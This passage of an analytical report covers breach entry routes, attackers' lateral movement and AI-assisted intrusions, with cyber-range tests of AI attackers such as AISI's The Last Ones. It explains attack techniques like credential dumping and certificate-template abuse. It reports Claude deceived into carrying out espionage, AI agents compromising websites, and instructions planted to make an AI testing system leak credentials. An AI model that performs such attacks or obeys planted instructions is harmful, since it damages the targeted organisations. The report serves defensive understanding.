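The 165 organisations all received a warning, but it was less clear how many lost data. The attacker may have had a password for some of them without stealing anything. Investigators also couldn't always tell which infected computer a password had come from.

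Mandiant would classify these intrusions under stolen credentials. Verizon would probably record credential abuse with third-party involvement, because the victims' data was on a supplier's platform. An analyst who could link the login to an infected laptop might instead treat the infostealer as the first known action.

The same attack would be harder now. In October 2024, Snowflake made MFA the default for people using newly created accounts, and it then began phasing out password-only logins. But in Verizon's 2026 data, some organisations on the platform still had administrator accounts without MFA.

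But attackers can also avoid the password login. Mandiant reports that some groups in 2025 preferred stealing session cookies and application tokens to guessing passwords. These cookies and tokens often remain valid after the user logs out, and using them doesn't trigger a new MFA request. According to Google, the Drift attackers searched the data they had copied for Snowflake access tokens. So a company could have fixed the weakness behind the 2024 thefts and still have left an access token for the same database in an old support ticket.

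### Chains of conditions

Each breach is counted under one route in the percentages, but the route alone was not enough to cause the damage in any of these cases. Suppose attackers hold 1,000 stolen passwords for a service, and 300 still work. If 100 of those 300 belong to accounts without MFA, and 20 of these accounts contain data worth stealing, there might be 20 breaches. A yearly report would list all 20 under stolen credentials. If the companies then turned on MFA for half of the 100 accounts, there would probably be about ten breaches, even though the attackers had the same number of stolen passwords.

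Which organisation can interrupt an attack also varies. Oracle's customers had no patch to install, but they could limit the server's connections to the internet. Drift's customers had no control over Salesloft's GitHub account, but they could decide how much of their data the application could read. M&S might have stopped the impostor with a stricter identity check. Once he was in, the size of the loss depended more on how M&S's systems were connected and how quickly it could rebuild them.

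These are judgements about what might have happened, and a single case can't test them. A stricter check at M&S might only have led the attackers to try another of its 50,000 users. Estimating how much a control helps requires comparing many organisations, as an insurer can.

### Why famous cases are not a representative sample

The public learned about the M&S attack because millions of people couldn't order clothes. Norman told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that he had reason to believe two major attacks on other large British companies in the previous four months had gone unreported, though he had heard this only from advisers. He supported a legal duty to report serious attacks to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

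Whether a detailed report appears also depends on who investigated. Mandiant or its parent company Google produced the main technical accounts of four of the five cases, so those accounts reflect Mandiant's clients and the campaigns that Google's researchers consider important. Security companies have much more reason to write in detail about a new zero-day or an unusual backdoor, which other organisations may need to be warned about, than about a dental practice that lost its files after someone guessed a password.

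None of the five intrusions is known to have begun with email phishing, password guessing or access passed on by another criminal, though all three are very common. Password guessing and passed-on access together started half of the ransomware cases in which Mandiant identified the route. The detection times are also unusual. M&S noticed its attackers after two days and the BRICKSTORM victims took more than a year on average, while the median across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days.

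The sums are also far from typical. In Verizon's data, the median ransom among victims who paid was $139,875. M&S's incident costs of £131.3 million were more than a thousand times as large, though a ransom is only part of what an attack costs.

Published cases can give a distorted picture of breaches when some are more likely to be reported than others. Suppose there are 1,000 breaches at small companies, 1% of which lead to a detailed public report, and 20 at large companies, half of which do. Each group would produce ten reports. Someone who read all 20 reports would conclude that large companies suffered half of the breaches, when their actual share was about 2%.

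## How intruders spread after entry

The attackers in the Oracle thefts found the documents they wanted on the first server they broke into. Many other intruders start on an employee's laptop or a VPN gateway and have to reach other systems before they can steal much or demand a ransom. Investigators probably have better evidence of how intruders spread than of how they got in, because the spread is more recent and involves more machines.

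### Between foothold and damage

After getting in, an intruder usually starts by finding out whose account they are using, what files the machine holds and which other systems it can reach. Mandiant recorded searches through files and folders in 33.5% of its 2025 investigations, and attempts to identify a machine's users in 24%. Intruders often move to other machines through the same connections the IT department uses. They used Remote Desktop Protocol, which lets someone control another Windows machine remotely, in 22.1% of cases, Windows file-sharing connections in 19.4%, and SSH, a text-based remote login, in 12.9%. The true figures are probably higher, because attackers had removed some traces of their activity in 24.8% of cases.

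In one 2025 ransomware case, an employee visited a compromised website and picked up a small program that downloads other malware. About 70 minutes later, the program installed a second group's tool for tunnelling into the network. Members of that group connected about 45 minutes later, explored the network, copied credentials and moved to other machines. They then stole terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware. Help Net Security reports that the group's hands-on activity began after 70 minutes, but according to Mandiant's own account it began after nearly two hours.

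Intruders put so much effort into credentials because a few systems control all the others. On a typical corporate Windows network, the most important is Active Directory, which stores the accounts and decides who may log in to what. In some of Mandiant's cases, attackers copied the whole Active Directory database, which compromised every user's credentials. Others forced password changes on administrators' accounts, which locked the defenders out during the attack. A company in this position may have to build a new Active Directory, and recovery can then take weeks.

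Hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines, give an attacker similar reach. An attacker can disable dozens of servers at once by encrypting the files in which a hypervisor stores its virtual machines, and the endpoint detection software inside those servers may never detect the attack. Some companies let any member of a certain Active Directory group administer their hypervisors. Mandiant saw attackers add an account they controlled to such a group, which immediately gave them administrator rights on every connected hypervisor.

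In another attack, the ransomware encrypted the network logs along with most of the virtual servers, so the victim struggled to work out what data the attackers had stolen. Losing logs this way may also help explain why Mandiant seems to have found no entry route in almost half of its ransomware cases.

Attackers go after backups because a company that can restore its systems has less reason to pay. In one case, attackers took stored passwords from the backup servers and deleted millions of backup objects from cloud storage. In another, the backups survived on storage that nobody could alter, but the attackers had deleted the settings that connected the backups to the virtual machines. The company needed lengthy help from the backup vendor before it could start restoring anything.

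Mandiant concludes that ransomware groups now care more about preventing recovery than about stealing data. It doesn't publish a count to support this. Elsewhere in the report, it reads its figures on techniques as a sign that criminals are moving from encryption towards data theft alone. Both could be true if fewer criminals use ransomware but those who do attack backups more thoroughly.

### Verizon's study of privilege escalation

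The 2026 DBIR includes a separate study of how attackers get from an ordinary account to an administrator's. Verizon took the 176 ATT&CK techniques listed under Privilege Escalation and Credential Access. ATT&CK suggests countermeasures for about nine in ten of them. Verizon sorted these countermeasures into four kinds and worked out how many of 157 techniques each kind would at least partly prevent. It then used other datasets to see how well organisations apply the countermeasures.

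| Fix | Techniques it helps against | How organisations were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting permissions | 65% | In 16% of organisations, an intruder with an ordinary account had at least an 80% chance of reaching a key administrator account or system |
| Safer configurations | 33% | 97% of devices failed the check on how many wrong passwords they allow before locking an account |
| Better passwords | 30% | In the median organisation, 4% of accounts had a password that had already leaked |
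| Patching | 10% | 26% of organisations still had a privilege-escalation flaw from 2021, and 11% had one from 2018 |

The shares add up to 138% because some techniques have more than one kind of fix. Restricting permissions would help against about 102 of the 157 techniques, and patching against about 16.

These are shares of a catalogue that counts each technique once, however often attackers use it, so they don't show what proportion of attacks each fix would stop. To find out which techniques are common in practice, Verizon compared published threat intelligence, the work of red teams (security professionals whom organisations hire to attack them), and a set of incidents detailed enough to match to ATT&CK.

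One of the most common techniques was to copy credentials from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. It appeared in 34% of the threat intelligence and 20% of the incidents. LSASS can hold the credentials of anyone logged in to the machine. If an administrator logs in to an employee's laptop to fix a problem, an intruder who already has strong rights on that laptop may be able to copy the administrator's credentials and use them elsewhere. Verizon lists the use of powerful accounts on ordinary machines among the ten most common attack paths. It also found that desktops were much less well protected than servers against this copying.

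Red teams relied on it less and more often went after certificates and the accounts that software uses to run services, some of which have weak passwords. Verizon thinks this is probably because many red-team exercises start by assuming a breach has already happened. An organisation that fixes only what its red team exploited could leave open the route that criminals use most.

Attackers exploited a software flaw to gain higher privileges in 9% of the incidents and 20% of the threat intelligence. Verizon also writes that 83% of incidents did not involve such an exploit, which implies 17% rather than 9%. Either figure is small, so patching probably does much less to stop an intruder who is already inside than to keep one out.

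Password complexity rules aren't enough on their own. In the median organisation, fewer than 1% of Active Directory accounts broke the rules, but 4% had a leaked password and about 6% had the same password as another account. In a company with 1,000 accounts, that would be about 40 accounts with leaked passwords and 60 with shared ones, and an intruder needs only one that has useful access rights.

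Permissions are harder to check because rights can form a chain. An ordinary account might be able to change a group's membership, and that group might administer a server where a more powerful account is logged in. Security teams can map these links as an attack graph. The 80% in the table comes from such maps, so it presumably means at least 80% of ordinary accounts had some path to an important one. It isn't a success rate for real attackers, who may not find the path or may set off an alarm.

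The study gives good reason to review permissions first, since this fix is relevant to twice as many techniques as any other. It doesn't compare organisations that applied a fix with similar ones that didn't, so a company can't use it to estimate how many intrusions a fix would prevent.

### Misconfiguration inside the network

Misconfigurations that victims reported as errors make up only about 1% of the breaches in Verizon's data, partly because of how VERIS classifies them. Misconfigurations, such as those in Active Directory certificate templates, matter much more once an attacker is inside.

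A company can use Active Directory Certificate Services to issue digital certificates, which people and computers can present instead of a password. A template sets out who may request a certificate and whose name can go on it. Some badly configured templates let an ordinary employee request a certificate in another person's name. An intruder with that employee's account can then get a certificate in an administrator's name and log in as the administrator, without exploiting a software flaw or learning the administrator's password. Changing that password may not keep the intruder out, because the certificate may still work.

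Mandiant found that in "many" of its 2025 ransomware cases, attackers had used such templates to create administrator accounts or impersonate existing ones. These accounts didn't need MFA and were exempt from the usual password changes. Mandiant doesn't give a number, but it probably handled only about 54 ransomware cases that year.

Misconfigurations help intruders spread more than they help them get in, because an outsider can reach only the few systems that a company exposes to the internet. Certificate Services, for example, normally issues certificates only to someone who already has an account on the network. An intruder with an account can look for mistakes in thousands of settings that outsiders never see. Many of these settings are years old, and the company may have had no reason to check them since they were made.

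Reports classify intrusions by how they began, which widens the gap. A case that started with a stolen password counts as credential abuse even if the attacker needed a bad template to get further.

Verizon's configuration checks suggest that insecure settings are common, but the failure rates overstate the problem. For instance, 90% of devices failed the demanding standard of requiring passwords of at least 15 characters, but a device that requires 14 fails just like one that requires six. By contrast, fewer than 10% failed the check for access token manipulation, in which an intruder borrows the rights of another user's running program.

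Intruders probably use misconfigurations more often to spread than to get in, judging by Mandiant's cases and the number of techniques that depend on settings. But neither Verizon nor Mandiant publishes the share of intrusions that spread this way, so there is no percentage to compare with the 1% for entry.

### Legitimate tools in place of malware

IT departments use remote monitoring and management software to control employees' computers remotely. Attackers use it too. Among breaches that Verizon classifies as system intrusions, attackers' use of this software grew by 240% in a year, while their use of backdoors and similar control programs fell by 27%.

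Growth of 240% means the share became 3.4 times as large, but it doesn't show how common the practice is. The share could have risen from 1% to 3.4% or from 10% to 34%. Some of the increase may also come from the organisations that began contributing data that year.

Remote-management products appeal to attackers. Security software often ignores them because the company's own administrators use them, and firewalls may already let their traffic through. The vendor also runs the servers that carry the connection, so the attacker doesn't have to set up any.

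Mandiant's data show a similar decline in BEACON, a well-known backdoor. It is part of Cobalt Strike, a commercial toolkit for security testers that criminals and spies have misused for years. BEACON appeared in 28% of Mandiant's investigations in 2021, and its share fell every year to 2% in 2025, which would be about eight cases. In ransomware cases, Mandiant found legitimate and commercially available tools much more often than malware. The most common were RAR, which compresses files and is useful for preparing stolen data, and nltest, a Windows utility that lists domain controllers.

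Attackers still use malware, even though BEACON has become less common. Mandiant found 224 malware families in its 2025 investigations, up from 205 the year before, and 36% of them were backdoors. In ransomware cases, one of the most common was the backdoor from AdaptixC2, a free toolkit for security testers. Some attackers have therefore probably replaced BEACON with a program that security software is less likely to recognise.

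Blocking known malware no longer catches enough intruders. A company can limit the damage by approving one remote-management product and treating any other as suspicious. But this won't help if the attacker takes over the approved product, as happened in some of Mandiant's cases. There, attackers used a company's own device-management system to reach its domain controllers or distribute ransomware.

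### Seconds, minutes and months

Published figures for the speed of intrusions range from seconds to months because they measure different things. CrowdStrike (2026) reports breakout time, the time from an attacker's initial access to their first move to another system. Mandiant reports hand-off time and dwell time.

| Measure | What it runs between | Intrusions covered | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
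| Hand-off time | The first group's access and the second group's access | The 9% of Mandiant's cases in which one group passed access to another | Median of 22 seconds |
| Breakout time | Initial access and a move to another system | Criminal intrusions observed by CrowdStrike | Average of 29 minutes |
| Dwell time | The attacker's entry and detection | All of Mandiant's cases | Median of 14 days, or 122 for espionage |

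The hand-off time is based on about 37 cases, if the estimated total of 412 is right. It has fallen from more than eight hours in 2022, largely because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection. Some ransomware groups advertise for such partners in advance and offer them 20% to 50% of the profits.

CrowdStrike describes its 29-minute average breakout time as a 65% increase in speed. That implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024, so the time fell by about 40%. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, which suggests the attacker had automated it. A few slow intrusions may have pulled the average up.

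Breakout time also excludes intruders who never move to another system, either because they fail to or because they don't need to. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes a criminal group that deceived employees by phone, took over their single sign-on accounts (one login for many services) and copied data from the company's online applications. In one incident, the theft came less than five minutes after the takeover. As in the Snowflake thefts, the attackers didn't need stronger rights or a second machine, so protections against lateral movement would not have helped.

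Dwell time depends more on what an attacker wants than on how fast he can move. A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to get paid, and the median dwell time in ransomware cases was nine days. Spies usually want to keep reading their victims' email for as long as possible. A group that hides as well as the BRICKSTORM intruders did could take over a second machine within minutes and still go unnoticed for a year.

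The overall median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise mainly to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who also had a median of 122 days. These workers were employees, so their dwell time is how long they held the job. A modest number of such cases can shift the median noticeably. If a tenth of all cases were long intrusions of these two kinds, excluding them would lower the median from 14 days to between seven and 14, since 41.5% of all cases came to light within a week. The increase is therefore weak evidence that defenders became slower at finding ordinary criminals.

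The median dwell time, the time between a break-in and its discovery, fell from 416 days in 2011 to 78 in 2018. Part of the fall must be due to the growth of ransomware, because ransomware attackers tell their victims about the attack. Dwell times also cover only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, so the most successful spies are missing from the data.

### Who notices the intruder

In 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim's own staff or security tools were the first to detect the intrusion, up from 43% in 2024. Ransomware victims were less likely to notice for themselves:

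| Who raised the alarm | All cases | Median dwell time | Ransomware cases | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | 52% | 9 days | 41% | 12 days |
| Police, a security company or another outsider | 34% | 25 days | 15% | 8 days |
| The attacker | 14% | 7 days | 44% | 5 days |

In the ransomware cases, victims who noticed an intruder themselves took a median of 12 days, while attackers needed a median of five to finish. These medians come from different cases, so the gap doesn't show that victims are slow. If an attacker encrypts everything on the fifth day, the victim can't discover him on the twelfth, so the intrusions that victims find for themselves tend to be the slower ones. Each median is also based on fewer than 25 cases, if the estimated total of 54 is right.

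Mandiant doesn't report how many of the 52% caught the attacker before any data left the network. It found evidence of data theft in 40% of all its investigations, but that figure can't be broken down by who detected the intruder, and missing logs may hide further thefts. The 52% could understate how well defenders do in general, because a company that removes an intruder from the first laptop seldom needs to hire Mandiant.

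Mandiant recorded two intrusions at one company in quick succession. The first began when a malicious advert led an employee to a doctored version of a popular program. The group behind the advert passed its access to a ransomware gang, which stole a large amount of customer data and encrypted systems across the network. While the company was still recovering, someone there ran another doctored program, and the same group passed the new access to a different gang.

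This gang created accounts and moved to other machines, but the security team removed it within two hours, while it was trying to collect credentials. Mandiant attributes the quick reaction to the team being on high alert after the first attack. But the team reacted to the gang's activity, not to the doctored program. If the team had spotted and removed the program straight away, it might have confined the intrusion to one machine.

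## AI use recorded in real intrusions

Breach records seldom show whether an attacker used AI. Most of the evidence comes from companies that provide AI models and can see what their users ask for, and from researchers who have found attackers' own servers. By late 2026, these companies and researchers had documented intrusions in which AI agents carried out most of the attack. The attackers in these cases mostly got in through software flaws, stolen or weak passwords and phishing, much as other attackers do.

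### What attackers asked Claude to do

Verizon worked with the US company Anthropic to analyse 793 attackers who had misused Anthropic's AI model, Claude, between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic had taken action against all of them for breaking its rules, and it classified their activity by ATT&CK technique. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Some wanted Claude to write code, and others had it carry out the technique.

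Most of the techniques were well known. The median technique already appeared in 55 malicious programs or hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue. Fewer than 2.5% were rare, meaning that the catalogue listed at most one program or tool that used the technique.

The data include 837 observations of attackers using AI to help gain initial access. Phishing made up 44% of these and exploitation of software flaws 32%. One attacker can account for several observations, so these percentages aren't shares of attackers.

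These figures aren't shares of successful entries either. An attacker may never send the phishing email Claude wrote, or a filter may block it. Anthropic sees the request but often not what happened afterwards. If, for illustration, 1% of the phishing requests and 5% of the exploitation requests led to a breach, there would be about four breaches through phishing and 13 through exploits, even though phishing requests were more common.

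Verizon compared the requests with its breach data and found that phishing's share of breaches had barely changed in several years, although the use of AI-written text in malicious emails had grown. It suggests that AI may help less experienced groups write better English without making them more successful against organisations. AI may also have helped criminals defraud individuals, but Verizon doesn't measure that kind of fraud.

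But the flat share is weak evidence that AI made no difference. If AI helped attackers equally with every route, the number of breaches would rise while each route's share stayed the same. The two periods also overlap only partly, because the Claude data run four months past the end of Verizon's breach data.

Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the 793 attackers as High or Critical risk. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) extended Anthropic's analysis to 832 accounts and found that the share rated at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Nearly all of that rise must have been in the medium category, because so few accounts scored higher. Better detection may have contributed to the rise. The scores measure how concerning an account's activity was and don't predict whether an attack would succeed.

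Attackers used Claude much more for preparation than for work inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues analysed accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in enough detail to classify. They found that 69% of these accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% used it for lateral movement. Anthropic may have banned some accounts before they got that far, so the 6.5% figure could understate how many attackers intended to use it this way.

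### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic calls the group responsible GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a handful of them.

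In the attacks Anthropic describes, the attackers got in by exploiting flaws in the targets' systems. People chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. They used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write programs and run commands. Claude searched the systems for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and reported what it had found. A person then had to approve the attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

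Once inside, Claude collected credentials and tried them on other systems. People approved the use of the credentials and decided what data to take. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. That percentage is a share of the work, not a success rate. If the "handful" of successful intrusions was five, the attackers got into about one target in six.

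Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers down, because they had to check its results. Its output sometimes listed credentials as found when they didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery.

Verizon would probably record the successful intrusions as exploits. Mandiant probably would too if the flaws had CVE identifiers, but Anthropic doesn't say which flaws Claude used.

Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing so little evidence. CyberScoop quotes the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that the company had given no indicators of compromise (traces, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that defenders can look for in their own systems). *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* raises the same objection. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, Meta's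 chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

LeCun's remark is about Anthropic's motives and isn't evidence about the attack. The missing indicators are a more serious problem, because outsiders can't check the entry route or the 80–90% estimate without them or the victims' names. Anthropic also first claimed that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

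Beaumont also said the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". Anthropic largely agrees, since it reports that the group relied on ordinary open-source testing tools. It claims that AI ran those tools with little supervision, which could be true even if every technique was old.

### FortiGate firewalls in early 2026

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, describes a much less skilled attacker. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, probably to make money.

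The attacker got in by scanning the internet for FortiGate devices with exposed management pages and trying weak, commonly reused passwords on accounts that had no MFA. Amazon's researchers saw no exploitation of FortiGate flaws, but the exposed pages were a misconfiguration that made the logins possible. Verizon would probably classify these entries as credential abuse, and Mandiant might call them brute force.

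FortiGate configuration files can contain recoverable VPN passwords. The attacker used passwords from these files to reach victims' internal networks, copied the complete credential databases of several organisations and targeted backup servers. AWS considers this consistent with preparation for ransomware, but doesn't report that the attacker deployed any.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write scripts and plan attacks. In one case, they gave an AI service a victim's full network layout and working credentials, and asked for a plan to compromise more systems. The plans were often technically accurate, but the attacker struggled when a network differed from the plan. The attacker recorded failed attempts against patched software and closed ports in their notes. They couldn't repair exploits that didn't work, so they moved on to easier targets.

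AWS believes that an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible given the number of custom tools, but trying common passwords on exposed devices is easy to automate without AI. AWS doesn't say how many devices the attacker tried, so the success rate is unknown. The 600 devices belong to fewer than 600 organisations, because some had several, and it is unclear how often the attacker got beyond the device itself.

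### Cases from the rest of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of them show how varied the entry routes were:

| Attackers | Main ways in | Human role | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Phishing that abused a real sign-in process; stolen VPN credentials in one case | Directed the intrusions and adjusted the AI's workflows | More than 20 organisations targeted; email stolen from at least eight |
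| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group | Mostly compromised credentials, many of them found in mobile apps and public code | Often set only general goals | Among other thefts, data from about 200 customers of one software supplier |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Exploits, weak or stolen credentials, exposed management consoles | Took part in the intrusions | About 50 organisations targeted; several compromised |
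| French-speaking political hacker | A previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, among others | Directed several AI agents | Internal access at 14 or more of 42 targets |

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show which routes are most common. The general methods were familiar, as Anthropic says, but AI also helped some attackers find new flaws. The Chinese-speaking group ran a research programme that reported more than a dozen possible zero-days in network appliances in one month. The group also developed some working exploits.

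One route doesn't fit well into the usual categories. A Russian-speaking criminal hid instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would read, and the system handed over the credentials it held. The attacker then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these attempts succeeded.

Independent researchers have also watched attackers use AI agents. *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whom Snorre Fagerland, of the security company NorForge, observed in October 2026. The hacker gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. From 25 September, the agents looked for flaws in the websites of online shops and other companies, including the manufacturers Deere and Cummins, and got into roughly one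 site in 12.

A successful intrusion typically took 23 hours, so a hundred would take about 2,300 hours if done one after another. The campaign had lasted only about 500 hours when Fagerland counted the results, so the agents must have worked on at least four or five sites at a time, not counting failed attempts. Fagerland put the cost of the AI services at around $5,000, or $50 per success and $4 per attempt. At these prices a low success rate hardly matters, whereas a human team would have had little reason to spend days on so many minor websites.

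Many of the intrusions may have done little damage. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the SharkNinja site that the agents entered contained only product support information. Compromising a website doesn't necessarily give an attacker access to the owner's internal network.

Mediafax's *Un hacker a spart peste 100 de site-uri folosind inteligența artificială* reports that the Israeli company Gambit Security found a campaign in September in which attackers using AI agents compromised 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 payment-card records.

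Governments had begun to confirm cases by November. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the country's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents succeeded. This is a poor guide to the agents' success rate, because failed attacks are less likely to be investigated. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) described an agent that tried to obtain cloud credentials from the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity blocked it, but related attacks obtained them from two other companies.

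*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 reported attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack in 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%). The database is based on published reports, so greater interest from journalists and security companies could explain part of the rise. Only 57 of its 289 cases since 2023 have reports from two or more independent publishers.

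### Mandiant's judgement on 2025

Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures, and does not consider 2025 to be the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Its investigators did find attackers using AI, for example in malware that queried a language model while running.

The 2026 cases contradict this less than they might seem to. The FortiGate break-ins resulted from weak passwords and missing MFA, which AI helped the attacker find and exploit on a large scale. An investigator could reasonably blame every one of these break-ins on a systemic failure. Mandiant's judgement is therefore good evidence that AI had not replaced the usual routes in 2025, but weaker evidence about how much of the attackers' work AI did.

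By November 2026, Mandiant and Google's threat researchers had seen much more AI use. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that they found attackers letting agents carry out whole stages of live attacks. In at least one case, AI turned a newly released patch into a working attack without human involvement. The basic methods were still stolen passwords and unpatched systems. But if more attackers can exploit a flaw within hours of the patch, exploits, though an old route, could account for a larger share of breaches.

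It is hard to say how common AI use has become, because most of it probably never appears in a published report. The 177 cases in the public database for 2026 are fewer than 1% of the number of breaches Verizon pooled for a single year.

Investigators normally work from what an attacker leaves on the victim's systems. A login with a stolen password looks much the same in the logs whether a person or an AI agent used it. An AI-written phishing email may just look well written. Very fast activity can suggest automation, but attackers also automate their work with ordinary scripts.

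Attackers' code sometimes contains signs of AI use. Amazon's researchers noticed comments that only repeated the names of functions, and tools that failed in unusual conditions. They learned much more from the attack plans and victim data that the attacker had left on a publicly accessible server. Fagerland likewise found hackers who had accidentally exposed their installations of Cairn, an open-source platform for running AI agents. Careful attackers are therefore probably underrepresented in the known cases.

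AI companies can see only the use of their own services, so they have no record of an attacker who runs a freely available model on their own computer. Attackers can also use someone else's account. The French-speaking hacker did this for a month with stolen API keys, the codes that programs use to connect to an AI service. The provider's records would initially have linked that activity to the keys' owners.

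Verizon and Anthropic compared only overall patterns in their data. Both datasets were anonymised, so the analysis can't show which, if any, of the 837 observations of AI help with initial access led to a breach in Verizon's data. An AI provider and an incident response firm could learn more by comparing their records of the same intrusion, because they could link the attacker's requests to the damage that followed.

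## Experiments with AI attackers on simulated networks

On a cyber range, researchers know that the attacker is an AI model and can record every command it runs. They can also repeat the attack with a different model or a larger budget, which nobody can do with a real intrusion. But they have to decide in advance where the attacker starts, which weaknesses the network has and whether anyone defends it, and these choices strongly affect the results.

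Models have improved quickly at these tests. *Incalmo* (2025) found that leading models were largely unable to attack networks of many machines on their own. By December 2026, two models had taken over a simulated network that its designers had expected to withstand every model released that year.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, built a test network called The Last Ones to simulate an attack on a company. The network has four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The attacking model starts without credentials. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

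The model works as an agent that runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. It has the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and some others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as copying sensitive data from a protected internal database. The route has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and includes exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs function. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. No model can process that much text at once, so the software condenses the earlier part of the attack during the attempt.

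A range like this tests whether a model can combine skills. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' cyber capabilities, notes that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. But tests that hide these failures should normally overestimate it, because they make a model look more capable than it is.

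AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack on The Last Ones in April 2026. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table also includes AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

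| Model | The Last Ones | Average steps completed | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | Not solved |

The April average of 22 steps includes three attempts that completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, a little over halfway.

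In a long attack, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole attack. If each of the 32 steps succeeded independently with probability *p*, the model would complete the attack with probability *p*³². A completion rate of 30% would correspond to a success rate of 96.3% per step, and a completion rate of 60% to 98.4%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how the completion rate could double without a large change in skill.

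Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable and succeeded in nine of 20 attempts between them, their scores would differ by three or more about 37% of the time by chance. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved, since no earlier model had finished that range. GPT-5.5's reported score also changed, from 2 out of 10 in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* to 3 out of 10 in AISI's later figure.

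Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached its budget of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would do better with a larger one. A failed attempt therefore shows only that the model didn't finish within that budget.

The earlier failures on Cooling Tower revealed little about attacks on industrial equipment, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both got stuck in the ordinary office systems that an attacker has to pass through first. The newer version of Mythos Preview got past those systems and completed the attack, though nobody was defending the network.

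AISI is cautious about generalising from these results because neither range had active defenders and models were not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. In April, it concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access.

### Why the attacker starts inside

AISI describes its first two ranges as networks "where initial access has already been gained". One reason to design a test this way is that it takes fewer attempts. If a model got in on one attempt in ten, researchers would need about 100 attempts to observe ten attacks on the internal network. If the test assumes the breach has already happened, they need only ten, and every model faces the same situation.

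A real attacker has to get into a network and then reach the goal from that foothold. If *e* is the chance of getting in and *c* is the chance of reaching the goal once inside, the chance of a successful attack is *ec*. A range with an assumed-breach start, where the attacker begins inside the network, measures only *c*. An attacker who got into 5% of targets and completed 60% of the attacks from there would succeed against 3% of targets, but a test that gave the same attacker a foothold would measure a 60% success rate.

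The number also can't simply be multiplied by an entry rate from breach records, because *c* depends on the kind of foothold, and the machine in a range may be quite unlike one that a real attacker gets into. An intruder might control an employee's laptop, which comes with the employee's account but also has security software and none of the intruder's tools. On The Last Ones, the model has plenty of tools but no account. Having the tools makes the test easier than a real attack, while lacking an account makes it harder.

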